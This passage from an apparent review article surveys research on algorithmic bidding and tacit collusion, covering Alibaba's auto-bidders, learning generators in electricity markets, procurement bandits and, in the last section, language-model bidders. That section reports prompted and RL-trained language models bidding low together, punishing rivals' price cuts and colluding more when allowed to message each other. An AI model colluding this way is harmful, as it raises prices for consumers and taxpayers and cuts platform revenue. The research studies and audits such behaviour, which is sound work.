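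Like the vehicles, these bidders learn with an actor-critic method. During training, the critic receives the actions of all three clusters as input, so the bidders are not independent learners even when their rewards are selfish. The table shows the merchants' sales in yuan.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bid manually | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
| Only cluster 1 learns, rewarded for the total | 4,040 | 806 | 4,157 | 9,004 |
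| Clusters 1 and 2 learn, rewarded for the total | 3,370 | 7,088 | 4,110 | 14,569 |
| All learn, each rewarded for its own sales | 1,590 | 4,763 | 11,845 | 18,199 |
| All learn, rewarded for the total | 1,185 | 698 | 17,617 | 19,501 |

Sharing the reward raised total sales by 7%, but two of the three clusters sold less. Cluster 2 sold 85% less than under selfish rewards, and even less than with manual bids. The overall gain is also uncertain, because results varied between runs by about as much as the two averages differ. Letting the critic see the other clusters' actions during training raised total sales more, without changing the rewards. Selfish learners reached total sales of 16,359 when the critic saw only its own cluster's actions, and 11% more when it also saw the others'.

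Selfish learning, by contrast, improved sales for every cluster compared with manual bidding. Manual bidders often spend their budgets early and drop out, so only merchants with money left can bid for later shoppers. When Jin and colleagues divided the merchants into more than four clusters, the learning programs also bid high at the start and dropped out early, although they could have waited for cheaper auctions.

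The merchants spent almost their whole budgets whichever reward they used, so the platform's revenue stayed the same. This happened because their budgets were tight. If bidders with little money pay less for each view, they buy more views and still spend everything.

### Why fully cooperative bidders bid low

Sharing the reward becomes expensive for the platform when budgets are looser. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed this with two Q-learning bidders in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*. At the largest budgets, selfish bidders created welfare of 56 to 58 and paid the platform 69 to 85, depending on how they split the budget. (Welfare and payments are measured on different scales.) Bidders that fully shared their reward created welfare of 64 but paid only 26 to 30.

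The shared reward depends only on who wins. If one bidder values a view at 10 and the other at 6, the total is 10 whenever the first one wins. Bids of 5 and 4 achieve this, and so do bids of 0.2 and 0.1. The lower bids also save money for later auctions, so learning pushes both bids down. A selfish bidder with a value of 6 would instead bid just above 0.2 to take the view, because it gets nothing when its rival wins.

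Low bids here are therefore a sensible way to pursue the goal the designers chose, and they can arise without a threat of punishment or errors in a Q-table.

Selfish rewards also led to waste when one of the two bidders had 70% of the combined budget, because that bidder won many views that its rival valued more. The shared reward reduced this waste by making the outcome depend more on the bidders' values and less on their budgets.

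### Dividing the reward by bids

Wen and colleagues' system, MAAB, gives each bidder a part of the total reward that grows with its bid:

reward of bidder i = total reward × exp(b_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(b_j/τ).

The temperature parameter τ sets the mix of competition and cooperation. Suppose the bids are 3 and 2 and the winner's value is 10.

| τ | Reward of the higher bidder | Reward of the lower bidder |
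|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Very large | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At a very low temperature the winner takes everything, as with selfish rewards. At a very high one the bidders share equally.

A bidder with the lower value v₂ can let its rival win and take at most half of the rival's value v₁, by bidding level with it (Wen and colleagues assume the rival wins ties). Or it can win the view and keep a larger part of the smaller v₂. If D is the gap between the highest and lowest bids allowed, giving way is the better choice against every rival bid when

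exp(−D/τ) ≥ 2v₂/v₁ − 1.

MAAB uses bids from 0 to 5 and a τ of 4, so a bidder lets its rival win whenever its own value is below about 64% of the rival's. (The paper prints the threshold for τ inverted, but its proof leads to the condition above.) The formula also keeps the price up a little, since the loser gets the most by bidding as close to the winner's bid as it can.

This support is not enough once budgets give bidders a reason to save, so Wen and colleagues added a second learner for each bidder, the bar agent, which sets a minimum bid, or bar. If the bid falls below the bar, the bidder and the bar agent both get zero reward. Otherwise, the bidder keeps its share of the total reward and the bar agent is rewarded with the auction price. The bars exist only in training, so unlike the reserve price that failed to restore competition among Q-learners, they never leave an item unsold in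 the live auction.

Wen and colleagues tested the bars on recorded Alibaba auctions, with three programs that bid for groups of advertisers seeking clicks, purchases or additions to the shopping cart.

| Minimum bid in training | Welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 | 99.6 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 | 114.3 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 | 164.9 |
| Learned for each bidder | 103.9 | 134.6 |

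The learned bars raised revenue by 35% while barely reducing welfare. The reason they work is less clear. With bids held fixed, a bar agent never earns less by choosing a lower bar, so its reward gives it no direct incentive to raise the bar. The bars may help simply because any bar just below the current bid penalizes further cuts.

The live test ran on 1% of Taobao's display traffic for five days in early 2021. Compared with selfish learners, MAAB raised welfare by 4.6%, and each of the three groups gained between 4% and 5%. The platform's revenue fell by 3.9%, a loss that the bars limited but did not prevent. Only the bidders gained in this test, although Wen and colleagues describe a balance of competition and cooperation as a way to a "win-win situation".

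### A revenue term in the training score

Three of the researchers behind the 2018 search system returned to the problem in 2021, in Guan, Wu and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021). They argue that both 2018 systems fail to rule out collusion on very low bids. Their own system, MACG, builds the platform's revenue into the score that selects the bidding programs:

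score = change in total sales − |change in platform revenue|.

The score is the percentage change in sales minus the size of the percentage change in revenue, both relative to Alibaba's existing bidding rule, which optimised each auction separately. If sales rise by 5% and revenue falls by 3%, the score is 2%. It is also 2% if revenue rises by 3%, because the designers did not want advertisers to pay for the extra sales through higher costs. The score penalises a loss of revenue but sets no limit on it, so a large enough rise in sales can still outweigh the loss.

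In MACG, each bid is a weighted average of a selfish bid, based on the advertiser's own goal, and a cooperative bid, based on expected sales. A neural network with fewer than 200 parameters changes the weights from auction to auction. To train it, MACG tries 10,000 random versions, keeps the best and varies them again, instead of using reinforcement learning. When choosing the best versions, it also counts the result of the worst-performing of three advertiser groups. This guards against sacrificing one group, as the shared reward did in Jin and colleagues' simulation.

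An offline test compared the full system with versions that used only one kind of bid. The figures are improvements in score over the existing rule, and a measure of cost is subtracted from the groups' scores.

| Bids | All advertisers | Click group | Purchase group | Cart group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish only | +5.3% | +4.9% | +6.4% | +7.8% |
| Cooperative only | +12.4% | +1.3% | +9.9% | +3.2% |
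| Mixed | +11.6% | +6.2% | +7.2% | +12.9% |

The mixture beat selfish bids on every measure. Cooperative bids did slightly better overall but left two groups with very little. One selection process tuned all the programs together, so even the selfish version was not a population of self-interested learners.

In a 15-day live test, MACG improved the overall score by 4.42% on average. Guan and colleagues do not report revenue separately, and the score treats a small loss and a small gain alike, so the test does not show whether the platform earned more. The bar agents and the revenue term address the same problem, but a bar makes low bids unrewarding for each program, whereas the revenue term lets individual bids fall as long as the platform's total income holds up.

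### Choosing among selfish outcomes

More recent work at Alibaba has moved away from shared rewards. Mou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, keep every bidder selfish and look for the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare. Each bidder sets its bids by multiplying its values by one number, as pacing programs do. In equilibrium, each bidder must either spend its whole budget or reach the highest multiplier allowed, since otherwise it could win more by bidding more.

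That condition protects the platform because a selfish bidder that cares only about value will not leave money unspent when a higher bid could win something. Bidders therefore cannot all bid low in a one-round equilibrium unless their budgets are very small. The low bids in the earlier experiments came from the shared reward.

An auction can have several equilibria with the same revenue but different welfare. In one example with three bidders and ten views, all three bidders spend their full budgets in both equilibria, so the platform earns the same revenue, but welfare is 36.5 in one and 38.4 in the other.

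Mou and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator with 1,000 bidders and 70,000 views, and retested two of the older systems. A penalty sets how strictly the method enforces equilibrium. The table gives changes relative to an earlier Alibaba system that optimises each bidder separately.

| Method | Welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' system | +0.8% | −2.4% |
| MAAB | +3.3% | −5.4% |
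| Equilibrium selection, penalty 10 | +18.0% | −9.0% |
| Equilibrium selection, penalty 50 | +5.5% | +3.1% |
| Equilibrium selection, penalty 100 | −0.6% | +6.8% |

As in MAAB's live test, both older systems raise welfare and lower revenue. The new method raises both welfare and revenue at a penalty of 50, but very weak enforcement helps the bidders and hurts the platform, while very strict enforcement does the reverse.

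The equilibrium is only approximate, because even at a penalty of 50, one bidder could have gained value worth 9.8% of total welfare by changing only its own multiplier. Mou and colleagues also report only the bidders' total, so some advertisers may have lost. The platform's software computes the multipliers for everyone, so the result doesn't show that independent learners would find this outcome.

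A second recent system, *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the rewards selfish and protects revenue through the auction's rules. In its test market, 48 advertisers all use learned bidding programs. Each program bids to win conversions for its own advertiser, within a budget and a target cost. Bids still tended to fall together, mainly when conversions were rare, so the researchers added a minimum price at 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original data. The programs had trained on old records and had never learned against each other, so coordination is an unlikely cause of the low bids, although the researchers call them collusive. Cautious bidding under uncertain returns seems at least as plausible. The researchers don't report how low the bids fell without the minimum price.

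Their own bidding program was also tested live for 13 days against the existing one on the video platform Kuaishou. Advertising revenue rose by 0.30%, and a measure of the conversions delivered rose by 0.68%. These gains are small, but both the platform and the advertisers as a group benefited without any shared reward.

### How much the shared reward adds

Selfish learning produced most of the improvement over manual bids in the older experiments. In Jin and colleagues' simulator, it raised total sales by 12,852 yuan, and sharing the reward added 1,302. The pattern was the same in MAAB's main offline test, where the three groups had equal budgets. Welfare was 64.5 with manual bids, 104.1 with selfish learners and 105.3 with MAAB, while revenue was 16.9, 86.8 and 80.6. All three groups won more value with selfish learners than with manual bids, and the platform earned five times as much.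 Both sides therefore gained if the advertisers wanted as much value as their budgets allowed, but advertisers that would rather keep unspent money may not have gained, because they paid far more.

Manual bids are easy to beat, so these gains are better evidence that fixed bids are wasteful than that selfish learners cooperate. The platform trained all the programs, and the further gains over selfish learners came after it changed the programs' rewards or chose among their outcomes. An advertiser with its own software would have little reason to accept such a reward, because it could keep a selfish program and collect the views that its rivals had learned to give up.

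Advertisers inside the system also have a reason to leave if their program yields to other bidders too often, as could have happened to the merchants in cluster 2. Guan and colleagues recognise this risk, and their formal problem requires that each advertiser using the platform's software do at least as well as it would by setting its own bids. However, the platform chooses programs by a score that tracks only the three groups, so an individual advertiser can fall below that level without affecting the choice.

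## Suppliers that bid in electricity and procurement auctions

Wholesale electricity markets and public procurement use reverse auctions, in which the bidders are sellers. Weak competition therefore raises the prices that electricity customers and taxpayers pay.

### How an electricity auction sets its price

A grid operator collects offers from generators and accepts the cheapest ones first, until supply meets demand. The last accepted offer sets the price that every accepted generator receives, whatever its own offer was. In the six-bidder reverse auction described earlier, by contrast, the broker paid the winner its own bid. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set in the Wholesale Energy Markets* explains that paying all accepted generators the same price gives sellers a reason to offer power at cost, because a generator that asks for more may not run.

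The argument is weaker for a firm with several plants. Suppose consumers need 95 megawatts (MW) whatever the price. Firm A owns a 50 MW plant with a cost of 20 per megawatt-hour and a 20 MW plant with a cost of 40. Its rivals own a 30 MW plant with a cost of 30 and a 40 MW plant with a cost of 70. If everyone offers at cost, A's second plant supplies the last 15 MW and the price is 40. If A offers that plant at 100, the rivals' 40 MW plant replaces it and the price rises to 70.

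| Per hour | Price | Firm A's profit | Rivals' profit | Consumers pay | Production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All offer at cost | 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 3,800 | 2,500 |
| A asks 100 for its second plant | 70 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 6,650 | 2,950 |

Consumers pay 2,850 more and the sellers gain 2,400. The other 450 is wasted because an expensive plant runs while a cheaper one stands idle. The rivals gain without changing their offers, so this is not collusion.

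ISO New England's *2025 State of the Market Report* calls Firm A's strategy economic withholding. In physical withholding, the firm does not offer the capacity at all, for instance by understating what a plant can produce. Either strategy is profitable only if the firm gains more from the higher price on the power it still sells than it loses in profit on the power it withholds. Firm A loses no profit on the withheld power, since its second plant earned none at a price of 40.

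Limits on power lines can give even a small generator this kind of market power. If a town needs 50 MW and its line can bring in only 30, the operator must buy 20 MW from the town's own generator, however much cheap power is available elsewhere. Such a supplier is pivotal, and it can ask for any price up to the legal cap. Operators therefore calculate separate prices for different places. Graf and Wolak (2025) argue in *Measuring Market Power in Network-Constrained Markets*, using evidence from the Italian market, that producers can also affect whether a line reaches its limit.

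A learning program that bids for a pivotal generator will learn that high offers are profitable whether or not its rivals cooperate. High prices alone therefore do not show that learning generators are colluding.

### Four learning generators on a small grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate the two causes. They simulated four generators with a total capacity of 157 MW on a grid with seven locations. Demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW. The generators' costs were either all 20 euros per megawatt-hour or varied, with the widest range being 1 to 40 euros. They ran each combination of demand and costs with and without limits on the lines, which gave 18 markets. Demand and costs stayed the same from round to round.

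Each generator splits its capacity into 12 equal blocks and picks a number β between 0 and 4,000. It then offers each block at

offer = true cost + β × position of the block,

where the position runs from 0 for the first unit of capacity to 1 for the last. With a cost of 20 and a β of 60, the first block costs 22.50 and the last 77.50. Offers can never fall below cost, so a generator that learns badly can only err upwards.

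After each round, a generator sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every location, but not the other generators' offers. It bases its next offer on a record of recent rounds. The generators learn with TD3, an actor-critic method for choices on a continuous scale, with a discount factor of 0.99. The critics use joint market data during training, so the generators are not strictly independent learners, though each one bids from its own record alone once trained. Training lasted 100,000 rounds, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measured the outcome over the last 10,000, after random exploration had ended.

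In the nine markets without line limits, prices were modestly higher than if the generators had offered at cost, and the markups followed no clear pattern. No generator is pivotal in these markets, since any three can supply at least 115 MW. In the nine markets with line limits, markups were much higher, rose with demand, and were highest when the generators had similar costs.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then looked for the markets where collusion was most plausible. They selected markets with fairly stable prices, offers that were not simply at the maximum, and at least one generator that could raise its immediate profit by changing only its own offer. Three markets met these criteria, all with line limits.

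### Three tests for tacit collusion

Each of the three markets went through the same tests:

1. One generator abandons its learned strategy and repeatedly makes the offer that maximises its profit in the current round. If the generators are colluding, the others should cut their offers, reduce its profit and later return to their old offers.
2. All the generators learn again with a very low discount factor and very little memory. Collusion depends on foresight and memory, so prices should fall.
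3. A solver replaces the learned strategies with best responses, one generator at a time. It takes the other generators' latest offers as given, works out how the operator would clear the market, and finds the most profitable offer. It then does the same for the next generator, and keeps going round so that the offers move towards a Nash equilibrium. Under collusion, the first generators to switch should gain initially but end up with less than they earned before.

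| Market, all with line limits | Rivals punish a deviation | Short-sighted learners | Best responses | Verdict of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes, all three rivals | No general fall in offers, but punishment disappears | Gain, then mostly lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, two of three rivals | No general fall in offers, but punishment disappears | Gain, then lower profits for all | Consistent with collusion |
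| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Offers barely change | No such pattern | Market power from the grid |

The case for collusion in the first two markets is weaker than these verdicts imply. Prices were expected to fall in the second test, but offers generally did not. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count the result as evidence of collusion, because the short-sighted generators no longer punished deviations. But a program with almost no memory can hardly react to an earlier deviation, so this was almost certain in advance. The fact that offers stayed high without any punishment is more informative. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that the line limits explain part of the high prices in these markets too.

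The best-response test cannot distinguish a generator that refrains from making a profitable offer from one that never discovered it. Either would gain when a solver found the offer and lose once the others responded. The sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited were of the second kind, and they reacted to a forced price increase just as they did to a price cut. A forced increase would be a useful fourth test here.

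An operator can limit high offers without knowing their cause. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, checks offers in areas with congested transmission lines, according to its *Local Market Power and Constrained off Watch Zone Mitigation*. If an offer is too far above a reference level and raises the price by more than a set amount, the operator replaces it with the reference level.

### Larger markets and real batteries

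In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 66 generators on a model of the British grid. Each generator learned from its own profit, and no critic used the others' data. In the market for the next day's power, the generators learned to offer power at about 1.5 times their cost. None could gain by raising its offer further alone, although they could have gained a great deal by raising their offers together. In the balancing market, which corrects the schedule during the day, a generator that raises its offer tends to lose sales to its competitors. Offers there fell during training to between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost, depending on the method.

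Independent learners used their individual market power but earned only part of what a cartel would have. In the market for reserve capacity, a generator could gain at most £0.08 million a day by raising its offer alone. If all 66 had raised their offers to £150, their combined profit would have grown by £9.05 million a day. The learned strategies earned only £0.56 million to £3.69 million a day more than honest offers. *PowerZooJax* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on a five-location grid, where learning generators made £395,000 a day, compared with £6,900 when they offered at cost and £598,000 at the highest permitted markup.

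Learners can also create the problem that the operator pays them to solve. In another of Pan and colleagues' markets, a local operator pays battery owners to relieve an overloaded line. The owners' programs learned to schedule charging so that the line overloaded more often. With 24 battery owners, the share of periods in which the operator had to buy relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%.

Evidence from a real market suggests that shared software is a greater risk. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in Australia, whose owners mostly leave the bidding to software from outside firms. Eschenbaum recalculated past auctions as if a battery had offered its withheld capacity at the market price. During the evening peak, some batteries passed up profitable sales that would have lowered the profits of competitors using the same software. They bid as if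 those competitors' profits counted as much as their own, much like Alibaba's programs when they shared a reward.

The effect appeared only where one software provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Eschenbaum estimates that the effect costs consumers $5.5 million a year. The study does not establish that the software learned this behaviour by trial and error, so it is better evidence about shared providers than about independent learners.

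### The Minimum Price Markov Game

In public procurement, the lowest bid usually wins and the government pays that bid. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) reduces this to a choice between two prices. A bidder with market strength β, a share between 0 and 1, can bid a fair price of (1 − β) times the contract's value, or a collusive price that is higher by a factor α. Bidders who choose the fair price share the contract in proportion to their strengths, and the rest get nothing. If everyone bids the collusive price, they share the contract at that price.

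With two equal bidders, a contract worth 100 and an α of 1.2, the fair price is 50 and the collusive price is 60. The table shows one bidder's payoff in the model, with no production costs deducted.

| | Rival bids 50 | Rival bids 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Bid 60 | 0 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the bidders' gain from cooperating comes entirely from the government. More bidders make cooperation harder. A bidder that undercuts the collusive price gets 50 instead of 30 when there are two bidders, and 80 instead of 19.20 when there are five equal bidders.

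Sadoune and colleagues tested five learning methods. Three were bandits that learned only from their own payoffs: Thompson sampling; ε-greedy, which usually picks the price with the best average payoff but sometimes picks at random; and UCB, which adds a bonus to prices it has seldom tried. The other two, D3QN (a form of Q-learning) and MAPPO (an actor-critic method), used neural networks. They also received data on how often each bidder had chosen each price, and on each bidder's average payoff and market strength. The table shows how often all the bidders chose the collusive price, with coin tosses for comparison.

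| Method | Two equal bidders | Two unequal bidders | Five equal bidders | Five unequal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 58% | 55% | 43% | 8% |
| D3QN | 16% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| MAPPO | 10% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| ε-greedy | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 3% | 3% |

Every method except UCB coordinated less often than coin tosses would have. Suppose the rival bids 60 with probability q, whatever the bidder does. Bidding 50 then earns 25 + 25q on average, which is always more than the 30q from bidding 60. Collusion also requires every bidder to bid high. If five bidders each independently bid high 90% of the time, all five do so in only 59% of auctions.

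This reasoning does not apply to UCB, because it never chooses at random. Two identical UCB bidders with the same payoffs make the same choice in every round, so they only see payoffs of 25 and 30 and never learn that undercutting would earn 50. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, prove that identical bandit algorithms without randomness always end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while a broad class of bandit algorithms that keep choosing at random never do in the long run.

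Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally withstands tacit coordination unless designers build it in, for example by letting the programs communicate. The UCB results show that designers can also build it in by accident, by giving competitors copies of the same predictable program. The effect mostly disappeared with five unequal bidders, whose different payoffs can put the copies out of step. (The degree of inequality is unclear, because the reported standard deviation of 0.5 is impossible for five shares that add up to 1.)

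### Why generators kept prices high and contractors did not

The results probably differ mainly because a generator behind a congested line still sells its power if it alone bids high, while a contractor that does so earns nothing, as markups were much smaller when Seredyński and Tsaousoglou removed only the line limits. Generators can also raise their offers gradually, while the contractors could only choose between a fair price and a collusive one.

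Having many bidders does not ensure competitive bids. Five contractors coordinated less often than two, but Pan and colleagues' 66 generators still bid well above cost. A congested line can leave a generator with few effective competitors, even if the whole grid has many.

The generators could also notice a sudden price cut more easily because they saw the prices of recent rounds. The neural-network contractors saw averages over all past auctions, and after 1,000 auctions a single low bid changes a rival's average by only 0.1 percentage points. This makes undercutting hard to detect and punish, and foresight does little to sustain collusion if bidders don't notice deviations.

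Finally, the generators stopped exploring before the final measurements, and their critics were trained on joint data. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy kept some randomness, which disrupts coordination. Neither study varied both the learning method and the market rules, so the size of each effect remains unknown. Training the contractors' five methods on the seven-location grid, with and without line limits, would show how much the results depend on the algorithm.

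## Language models as bidders

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It can bid in an auction without practice, whereas the learning bidders in earlier sections needed thousands or millions of rounds. A user describes the auction in a written instruction (the prompt), adds the results of recent rounds and asks for the next bid.

A prompted model does not learn the way those bidders do. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed, and past rewards affect its bids only through the prompt. Researchers can also train a model further by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make profitable outputs more likely. Nearly all the experiments below used prompted models, so they are better evidence of how a general-purpose model reacts to an auction than of the effects of self-interested training. The main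 exception is *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), which trained small models on the profits they earned, though in pricing and trading rather than auctions.

### One sentence in the prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) adapted Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, replacing the Q-learners with prompted copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each run lasted 300 auctions, and both bidders valued every item in it at the same amount, either 1, 3.2 or 10. After each auction, each bidder received its result and the lowest bid that would have won. Each bidder's prompt listed its results from the last 100 auctions and included notes the model had written for later use.

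Two versions of the prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority and instructed the model to explore different strategies. They differed only in one reminder. Version A1 stated that lower bids mean lower payments and so more profit from winning, while version A2 stated that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true of any first-price auction, and neither suggests cooperating with the other bidder.

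With A2, the models bid about their full value, which is the one-round equilibrium, and each earned 0.6% of the item's value per auction. With A1, they often bid well below their value, and each earned 11.5%. The platform receives whatever the two bidders don't keep, so its revenue was about 99% of the item's value with A2 and 77% with A1.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners cost the platform far more than the GPT-4 bidders did, but they took up to a million auctions to learn to bid low, and telling them the lowest winning bid restored competition. The GPT-4 bidders were also told the lowest winning bid, but those with A1 still bid low.

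The experiment had only 12 runs for each prompt, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Fish and colleagues repeated their main pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The median price was 1.72, still well above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the joint-profit price of 1.92. They did not repeat the auction, so the 77% figure may not hold for current models.

Language models do not always bid low either. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models that reasoned step by step bid much like risk-averse people in classic auction formats. Risk aversion usually benefits the platform in a first-price auction, because a cautious bidder bids higher to reduce its chance of losing.

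An advertiser also can't count on profiting from a prompt like A1 if its rival uses a different one. In the pricing experiments, Fish and colleagues paired a seller whose prompt led to high prices with one whose prompt mentioned the benefits of undercutting. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt earned more.

Companies can also let software write the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) revised sellers' prompts automatically to raise profits, and the sellers' tacit collusion became more stable. The behaviour carried over to markets not used in the optimisation. The revised prompts included advice to keep a steady discount relative to the rival and avoid ties. This is learning from rewards, but it changes the prompt rather than the model's weights.

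### How the model sees the market

The format of the market data also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller serves the whole market. This is in effect a first-price reverse auction with the customers as the buyer. All the language models were prompted.

In one design, each seller saw the full record of both sellers' recent prices and chose a single price every period. Two such sellers could keep prices well above cost. In another, each seller received a summary of its results and, every 25 periods, assigned probabilities to a range of prices, and a program drew prices using those probabilities. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. When an attempt at a high price failed, the summary showed a poor result, and the seller shifted probability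 to lower prices. The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

Bichler and colleagues also had the language models compete against ordinary learning algorithms. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price when they faced each other. The language models adapted much faster and earned more by undercutting these algorithms while the algorithms were still exploring. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

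### Waiting for a higher payout

In a standard Dutch auction, the price falls until a buyer accepts it. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) studies repeated Dutch auctions in which the platform posts a payout and prompted language models decide when to accept it. The platform pays the bidders, as in a reverse auction. If the payout rises over time, the bidders all gain by waiting, but each has an incentive to accept just before the others.

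Tolety derives a threshold above which collusion can last as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This means that no bidder can gain by abandoning the collusion, and that the others would find it worthwhile to carry out their threat to punish a bidder who did.

A simpler textbook calculation shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose n bidders share a gain of G equally in every round, and all earn nothing after anyone breaks ranks. A bidder that cheats takes the whole of G once. Holding out is worthwhile if

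G/(n(1 − γ)) ≥ G, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where γ is the discount factor. The threshold is 0.5 with two bidders, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten.

The simulations fitted the theory. In small auctions, payouts settled above the competitive level, but they fell back towards it as the number of bidders rose. The models coordinated without exchanging messages, in two main ways. Some accepted at a focal point, a moment distinctive enough for several bidders to choose independently. Others held out patiently, in line with the incentives in the theory. Tolety concludes that changing the structure of the market can reduce collusion more than limiting the models' abilities.

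Models that simply tend to wait would also produce high payouts, so high payouts alone do not show that the models feared retaliation. Payouts to such models would also fall as more bidders joined, because one impatient bidder is enough to end an auction. Forcing one model to accept early and watching the others in later rounds would help separate these explanations.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. The sellers were prompted language models, and they colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but the sellers colluded sooner and more strongly when an authority figure pressed them to make more profit.

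### Bidders instructed to cooperate

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language models lowered their bids together until they reached what the researchers call the social welfare solution. They used prompted Gemini Pro models in an auction that divides capacity among all the bidders. Each bidder pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total. If the whole capacity is worth V to a bidder that bids x while the others bid y in total, the bidder earns

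V × x/(x + y) − x.

In the main example V is 2, and in the one-round equilibrium two such bidders each bid 0.5. In one game, the first bidder dropped to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first then kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that both would earn 0.90 if the second matched it. The table gives the payoffs from the formula, assuming both bidders have a V of 2.

| Bids | First bidder | Second bidder | Platform | Welfare |
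|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Yao and colleagues define social welfare as the bidders' combined payoff after payments, excluding the platform's revenue. By that definition, welfare rises from 1.00 to 1.80. If we include the platform, welfare does not change, because the bidders' entire gain comes from the platform. Selfish bidding in this type of auction can waste capacity by giving too much of it to a bidder who values it less. Cutting all bids by the same factor cannot correct this waste, because each bidder's share stays the same.

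The prompt also supplied much of the strategy. It included an explanation that everyone would profit from proportionally lower bids, a goal of low-bid cooperation, and advice to signal with a very low bid and punish a rival that took advantage. The experiment therefore shows that the models can carry out a collusive plan without exchanging messages, but it is much weaker evidence that they would come up with one. When their goal was only the highest payoff in the current round, they settled at the equilibrium. When their goal was the highest total payoff over many rounds and the prompt contained no plan, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

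Even with the plan, groups of more than two bidders behaved erratically when they saw only the total of the bids. They cooperated when they could see each other's bids. A bidder can calculate its own payoff from the total, but it can't tell who has cheated. In a related game about production quantities, cooperation weakened in the ninth of ten rounds and ended in the tenth, when cheating could no longer jeopardize future cooperation.

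### Training on market rewards

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself in the two-seller pricing game where Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learners set high prices. Most of the training used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model that initially charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival.

The training method, GRPO, works by comparison. It runs a group of eight sessions with the same random draws and credits each price with the discounted profits that follow it. Prices with above-average credit then become more likely. Tran and Yu trained separate versions of the model against three kinds of rival:

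- copies of itself, which changed as it learned;
- a "tit-for-tat" seller, which always copied the model's last price;
- a cheater, which undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods unless a costly price war deterred it.

To test whether punishment kept prices high, they copied a running market and made one seller in the copy cut its price for one period. They then compared how the rival behaved in the two markets. A seller that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price after a rival's cut, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. The response therefore counts as punishment only if it is stronger than this and makes the cut unprofitable for the seller that made it.

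The table shows how two copies of each trained model behaved toward each other in the first training run. A price index of 0 corresponds to the competitive price and 1 to the monopoly price.

| Trained against | Price index | Profit relative to competition | Rival's response to a 10% price cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.1 | 0.13 | None | Yes |
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | None | No clear effect |
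| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | None | Yes |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No |

Training the model against copies of itself is the setup closest to the self-interested learners in earlier sections, and it brought prices down almost to the competitive level. The model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, whatever its rival charged. The copies rarely undercut each other systematically, so the model never had a reason to react to its rival's price.

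The last two rows show nearly the same prices and profits, but for different reasons. When trained against tit-for-tat, the model learned that undercutting leads to lower prices later, so it kept its price high. But it did not learn to punish anyone, and two copies of it could each have earned more by undercutting. When trained against the cheater, the model learned to match price cuts. Two copies of this version did punish each other, although neither had been trained to do so. The effect was fragile, because only four of nine training runs produced it and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

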